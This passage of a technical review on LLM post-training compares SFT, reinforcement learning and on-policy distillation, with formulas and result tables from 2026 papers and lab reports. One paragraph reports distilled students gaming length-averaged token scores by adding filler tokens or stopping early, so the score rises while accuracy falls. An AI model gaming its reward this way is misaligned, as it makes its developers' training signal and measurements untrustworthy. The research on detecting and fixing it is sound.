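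### Where the demonstrations came from

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless it specifies the source of the demonstrations. The responses in an SFT dataset could come from a person, a stronger model, a long search, or the model's own filtered attempts, and the same loss has very different effects in each case.

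One proposal is to ask whether training makes a model more likely to do things it could already do (elicitation) or lets it do things that were previously out of reach (creation). A behaviour is out of reach if the model would not produce it in any realistic number of attempts, even if its probability is not exactly zero. Distillation and reinforcement learning can each elicit existing behaviours or create new ones.

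Elicitation can still produce large gains. Under the penalized objective, a rare response A overtakes a common response B if

$$R(A)-R(B)\;>\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}$$

If A is correct, B is wrong and A starts out 1,000 times less likely, A overtakes B once β falls below about 0.14. A model can therefore go from almost always giving the wrong answer to usually giving the right one without learning to produce any answer it couldn't produce before, so pass@1 alone cannot settle the dispute over new abilities. The formula is only a rough guide to many recent runs, including those by Yue and colleagues, because those runs omitted the penalty.

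The results above look less contradictory when sorted by the source of the demonstrations:

| Source of the demonstrations | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger model trained by reinforcement learning | *DeepSeek-R1*; Hu and colleagues | Distillation clearly better |
| Stronger model from the same company, trained by reinforcement learning | *Magistral* | About equal, and both together better |
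| Same model after reinforcement learning | Kim and colleagues | About equal |
| Same model before reinforcement learning, correct answers only | Kim and colleagues | Reinforcement learning clearly better |
| Program that knows the correct answers | Sagtani and Garg | SFT far better, with little left for reinforcement learning to add |
| Examples that follow a single rule | Chu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning better when the rule changes |
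| About 20 teacher solutions per round, followed by reinforcement learning | Cai and colleagues | Combination usually better than reinforcement learning alone |

*Magistral* fits this ordering least well, since its teacher was clearly stronger than the student and imitation still had no overall advantage over reinforcement learning. The first row applies to most developers, because someone else has usually trained a stronger model that they can copy. The developer of the strongest reasoning model has no such teacher, so its best available demonstrators are people, its own earlier models, and its current model given many attempts and a checker.

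## On-policy distillation and reports from production training

In most of the comparisons above, the distilled student learned from solutions its teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions itself, as in reinforcement learning, but the teacher grades every token and the student still learns to match the teacher. Several laboratories now use this method to finish training their main models, often with teachers they trained by reinforcement learning for this purpose.

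### How the algorithm works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes one round of training:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to the same tokens. This takes a single pass over the text, because the teacher writes nothing.
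3. Each token gets a score, which is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.2, the score is log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. Training for the highest total score is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence:

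$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and s_t is the prompt plus the text so far. SFT on the teacher's answers minimizes the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies and averages over the teacher's text. Forward KL mainly penalizes the student for giving low probability to text the teacher might write, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for writing text the teacher would not.

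### Why the optimum is the teacher

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the highest possible average score is zero, and only an exact copy of the teacher achieves it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show how this fits the usual penalized objective. For any reference model π_ref, minimizing the reverse KL divergence is the same as solving

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

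On-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a reward of r = log(π_T/π_ref). The best policy is π_ref × exp(r), which equals π_T. The verifier here measures only how closely the student's text resembles the teacher's.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of the difference between resembling the teacher and being correct. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher, which answers the question correctly, gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. These scores located the mistake far better than an outcome reward could, but the wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

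Experiments confirm that the teacher's skill matters less than which tokens it prefers. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it towards its version from before that training, and it lost all its gains. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell back to the same level. The larger teacher had not been through the same reinforcement learning, and on the student's text it preferred nearly the same tokens as the student's earlier version.

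### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

An outcome reward gives one score per attempt, while a teacher gives a score to every token. Distillation therefore needs fewer attempts and can use unfinished ones. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the costs in its technical report on Qwen3, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
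| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored 6.8 points higher on AIME than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the GPU time, 1,800 hours. As with ordinary distillation, that figure excludes the GPU time spent training the teacher.

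Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation part. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model reached 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The laboratory estimates that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. Distillation used about a ninth of the compute of that longer SFT run if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. These ratios rely on extrapolating the SFT trend. The laboratory did not run reinforcement learning itself, so the Qwen figures are more direct evidence of how distillation compares with reinforcement learning.

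Developers can also use on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), students trained this way scored an average of 7.28 points higher on eight text benchmarks than students trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 11.70 points higher than students that had SFT before reinforcement learning. On twenty tasks with images, the leads were only 1.34 and 1.69 points.

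### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how far on-policy distillation can take small models. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students had 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Each student trained either to answer directly or to reason at length first. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, where "many" means that at least one of 32 or 48 attempts was correct:

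| Student | Before: one attempt | Before: many | After: one attempt | After: many | Teacher: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 79.1% | 59.5% |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% | 85.7% |
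| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 52.1% | 85.7% |

One limit on distillation is what the student could already solve when given many attempts. In all 27 combinations of student, test and training route, the student's accuracy in one attempt after distillation was lower than its accuracy over dozens of attempts before. This limit is loose because it compares one attempt with dozens. Accuracy over many attempts changed little in most cases, and problems the student had never solved before training supplied at most an eighth of the gain, which is stronger evidence. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student with long reasoning, whose accuracy over many attempts on AIME 2026 rose from 40% to 70%.

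The teacher's accuracy also limits the student's, and smaller students fell further short of it. With direct answers, the largest student reached 92% of the teacher's accuracy and the smallest reached 55%. With long reasoning, they reached 76% and 34%.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit on which problems students can solve, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled students were clearly ahead of the base model with 64 attempts or fewer, but the base model caught up with more attempts. On-policy distillation therefore resembles reinforcement learning in this respect, whereas SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions let students solve problems that their base models could not.

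The direction of the KL divergence probably explains part of this difference. If a student gives a necessary step a probability of one in a million, it almost never writes that step, so the teacher almost never scores it. Some developers compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, but the reverse KL update still weights each token by the student's probability. SFT on the teacher's text raises the probability of the step directly. Thinking Machines Lab therefore uses SFT first, to bring new tokens within the student's range, and then on-policy distillation.

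### Whether it matters who writes the text

On-policy distillation usually differs from SFT in two ways. The student generates the training text, and the loss is reverse KL instead of forward KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied these two factors separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using text from either the teacher or the student and either forward or reverse KL, at two learning rates.

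The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for both sources of text and both learning rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. The learning rate had the largest effect on forgetting, and who wrote the text had little effect. At the lower rate, the students' average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at the higher rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

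These results cast doubt on the idea that the method works because the student trains on its own attempts. The compounding-error theorems suggest that this should help, and students that trained on their own text did do better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, with either direction of KL. But this lead did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning, unlike the lead in *RL Starts before RL*. The off-policy runs by Piskorz and colleagues also used the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which contain more information than the written answers used in ordinary SFT, so their comparison does not show that plain SFT is as good.

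In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter student learning mathematics from a 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 35.1% after plain SFT and 42.6% after on-policy distillation. The two methods differed both in which model generated the training text and in the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible for the gap.

### Where the teacher's scores mislead

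DAgger assumes that the demonstrator can give a useful label in any situation the learner reaches. A language model can always compute a probability, but that probability may not be a useful label.

In *Solving Without Stopping*, students that reasoned at length soon stopped ending their reasoning. The smallest student finished its reasoning in 58% of training responses at first, but in only 11% within a few steps. The teacher agreed with many of the stops that students made. But in a typical response that ran on, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so its probabilities didn't indicate where a better stopping point would have been. Training mostly kept the stops that followed correct answers and removed the rest, and few of the smallest student's stops followed correct answers. It often reached the right number early in its reasoning and then kept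 writing until it hit the length limit.

A stronger teacher can also give worse guidance. Wang and colleagues distilled four teachers into the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The student of the strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, scored only about 2% on AIME 2025, while a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student. To explain this, they compared the average token scores on the student's correct and wrong answers. The strongest teacher gave the wrong answers higher scores on average.

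Li and colleagues had more success with a different 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO. Like the student, this teacher had started from a base model, and their token probabilities were already more similar. A teacher's similarity to the student is therefore probably as important as its accuracy.

Under the exact reverse KL objective, a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable". But developers often average the token scores over the length of the answer, and Wang and colleagues found that students can exploit this average. For example, a wrong answer of 500 tokens with a total score of −50 averages −0.1 per token. If the student adds 4,500 filler tokens on which both models agree, the total stays the same but the average rises to −0.01. In one run, answers grew until they hit the length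 limit, and accuracy fell while the average score rose. In another, the student learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. Limiting the size of each token's score prevented both problems.

### Amplifying the teacher's improvement

A student can aim above its teacher if the reward no longer has the teacher as its optimum. Yang and colleagues do this by multiplying the reward log(π_T/π_ref) by a factor λ. The best policy then becomes

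$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the student's target is the teacher. With λ above 1, a method called ExOPD, the student moves further from the reference model than the teacher did, in the same direction.

Suppose there are two possible choices, and the teacher's training raised the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.5. The odds went from 1 to 4 to even, a fourfold increase. With λ = 2, the odds increase sixteenfold, to 4 to 1, and the student's probability becomes 0.8. The student is now better than the teacher if the choice is a good one, but if it is a mistake, the student makes it 80% of the time.

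When the teacher is the reference model after reinforcement learning, the difference between the two models contains information from the verifier. Under the penalized objective, log(π_T/π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying this log-ratio by λ has the same effect as running the teacher's reinforcement learning with a smaller penalty, β/λ. ExOPD therefore gets its advantage from the verifier that trained the teacher, without using that verifier again. It also has the same risk of overoptimization.

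In practice, the safe range for λ was narrow. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four competition tests from 15.4% to 46.0%. They then distilled this teacher back into the original model. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 46.5%, about level with the teacher, and ExOPD with λ = 1.25 reached 48.0%. On coding, the teacher scored 61.2% and the ExOPD student 62.1%. At λ = 1.5, training sometimes became unstable and results got worse.

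Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so extra training steps alone don't explain ExOPD's lead. That lead was small, however, and the student and teacher were the same size. When the teacher had 30 billion parameters and scored 59.7%, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3% with ExOPD and 42.6% with ordinary distillation, both far below the teacher's score.

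### Using the student's own changes

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observed that much of the teacher's feedback concerns style. On one student's answers to mathematics problems, the average gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities was 3.5 times as large for wording and formatting tokens as for mathematical tokens. A student trained on this feedback spends much of its training copying the teacher's style.

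Their method, SD-OPD, takes the size of each update from a different comparison, between the student and its own pretrained base model. This difference reflects what the student has learned since pretraining. The teacher decides only whether an update goes ahead, which happens when its preference points in the same direction as the student's change. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

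| Teacher and student | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | SD-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B to Qwen 1.7B | 42.87% | 47.08% | 52.64% | 62.03% |
| Qwen 30B to Qwen 1.7B | 43.15% | 44.97% | 53.14% | 73.82% |
| MiMo 7B to Qwen 1.7B | 50.65% | 44.40% | 59.29% | 70.20% |
| Qwen 30B to Qwen 4B | 62.79% | 67.10% | 70.55% | 73.82% |
| Qwen 30B to Qwen 8B | 65.74% | 67.04% | 76.11% | 73.82% |

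Only the 8-billion-parameter student passed its teacher on average, by 2.29 points. It did better than the teacher on four of the six tests.

ExOPD did worse than ordinary distillation when the teacher was Xiaomi's MiMo model. Fang and colleagues do not isolate the cause. If the reference is the student's starting model, ExOPD amplifies every difference between two companies' models, which could easily do harm. Yang and colleagues had warned that the signal is noisier when the reference is not an earlier version of the teacher.

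SD-OPD needs the teacher to filter updates, even though it mostly ignores the strength of the teacher's preferences. When Fang and colleagues applied every update without filtering, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers shrank to 5 to 13 tokens, and it scored zero on all six tests.

The student that beat its teacher may also have been more capable than its scores showed. Fang and colleagues trained and tested it in the mode that answers without a separate reasoning phase. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.5% in that mode and 85.7% when it reasoned at length, on a partly different set of tests. SD-OPD may have brought some of the model's existing reasoning skill into its direct answers. If so, the student beat its teacher but perhaps not the best available demonstrator, which could have been the same model reasoning at length.

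### Borrowing a weaker model's gains

Reinforcement learning is slower on large models because they take longer to generate each attempt. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore run it on a small model and transfer the improvement to a larger one. Their method, Direct-OPD, rewards the larger model for each token according to how much reinforcement learning changed the small model's probability of that token. A penalty keeps the larger model near its own starting point.

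Suppose a strong student chooses a good approach 40% of the time, and reinforcement learning has raised a weak model's probability of choosing it from 10% to 20%. Ordinary distillation from the improved weak model would lower the student's probability to 20%. But reinforcement learning multiplied the weak model's odds by 2.25, and applying the same factor to the student's odds would raise its probability to 60%.

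In the Direct-OPD experiments, reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter student from the same family started at 56.7%. Distilling the improved small model into it lowered its score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. Direct-OPD also raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.5% to 77.6%.

Feng and colleagues also compared this indirect route, reinforcement learning on a small model followed by transfer to a 7-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning directly on the larger model. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the larger one. The transfer took another four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the indirect route produced the better 7-billion-parameter model.

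The scores are reliable only on text that the small models can evaluate. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave better results than training on the first 6,000, probably because the small models' preferences become less informative further into a stronger model's reasoning. The best penalty also depended on the pair of models. Still, the results show that a demonstrator can be useful even when copying it would do harm, provided the developer also has the version of the demonstrator from before reinforcement learning.

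### Production training in 2026

In an earlier report, DeepSeek found that distillation improved small models with less compute than reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company also uses distillation to build its largest models. It first trains a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by SFT and then GRPO. The final model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation, which entirely replaced the previous version's stage of reinforcement learning on all kinds of task together. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the specialists. DeepSeek computes it over the whole vocabulary because scoring only the sampled token gave noisier updates and often made training unstable.

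DeepSeek still relies heavily on verifiers, but at an earlier stage, when it trains the specialists. The specialists learn from programs that check answers where such programs exist. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek writes scoring guidelines and has the model itself judge attempts against them. It trains this judging ability by reinforcement learning too. The final model then imitates the specialists, which DeepSeek trained to serve as its demonstrators.

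Other laboratories give similar reasons for separating the two stages. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says its developers found it difficult to get good results in every domain from a single reinforcement learning run. They instead merged specialists, using the difference between each specialist and its own base model as the training signal, much as Direct-OPD does. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt is assigned to one specialist, and the student is trained only to imitate that specialist.

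NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses more stages. The student goes through SFT, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and a short distillation warm-up before it learns from specialist teachers in repeated rounds. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined as it continued. Li and colleagues list GLM-5, another Chinese model, among those that use on-policy distillation after pretraining.

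Distillation can also restore skills that reinforcement learning has damaged. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on instruction-following made the model excellent at that task but worse at mathematics and reasoning. The developers then distilled from two teachers, using the new model for instruction-following prompts and the version from before reinforcement learning for all other prompts.

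Most of these recipes have the teachers as their optimum. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an outcome reward to the teacher's token scores:

$$\text{score of token } t\;=\;\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}\;+\;\alpha\,A_{\text{outcome}}$$

A_outcome is high when the whole attempt did well, and α sets its weight. An idealized version with a reward R of 0 or 1 is the usual penalized objective with the teacher in place of the starting model. Its best policy is π_T × exp(αR), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and α = 1, that policy is right about 86% of the time. A survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), says that the same term in the later MiMo-V2.5 keeps the student from being limited by any single teacher.

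Xiaomi reports that the MiMo-V2-Flash student matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most domains. This is some of the most relevant production evidence because it compares the student directly with its demonstrators. But the student learned from both several teachers and a verifier, so the result does not show which mattered more. Combining teacher and verifier signals also does not guarantee that a student will match its teacher, since the similarly trained student in *Residual Advantage* stayed below its own.

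*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trains specialist teachers with reinforcement learning only on tasks that a verifier can score. For open-ended tasks without a reliable reward, it trains the teachers by SFT on high-quality synthetic demonstrations.

Many laboratories use this division of labour, which is good evidence that it works at scale. Their choice is weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because laboratories copy methods from one another's reports and also consider cost and convenience. A finished model can't show how it would have turned out with a single reinforcement learning run across all domains. Controlled experiments by Li and colleagues support one part of the practice. Teachers that had gone through extra reinforcement learning improved their students much more than teachers from the same training pipeline as the student, even when both kinds scored higher than the student.

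### Results that no demonstrator had given

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026). The model exceeded every available demonstrator on this problem, since nobody had a proof to demonstrate. But the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Language models also learn by imitating a vast amount of human mathematics, and a new proof can combine known techniques in a new way. A long search with many attempts and careful checking could also have found a proof that the model would rarely produce in one try. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to a model trained only by imitation,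 with the same number of attempts and the same checking, and repeat this on many open problems. AlphaGo Zero is more informative because Silver and colleagues could compare it with a network trained only by imitation.
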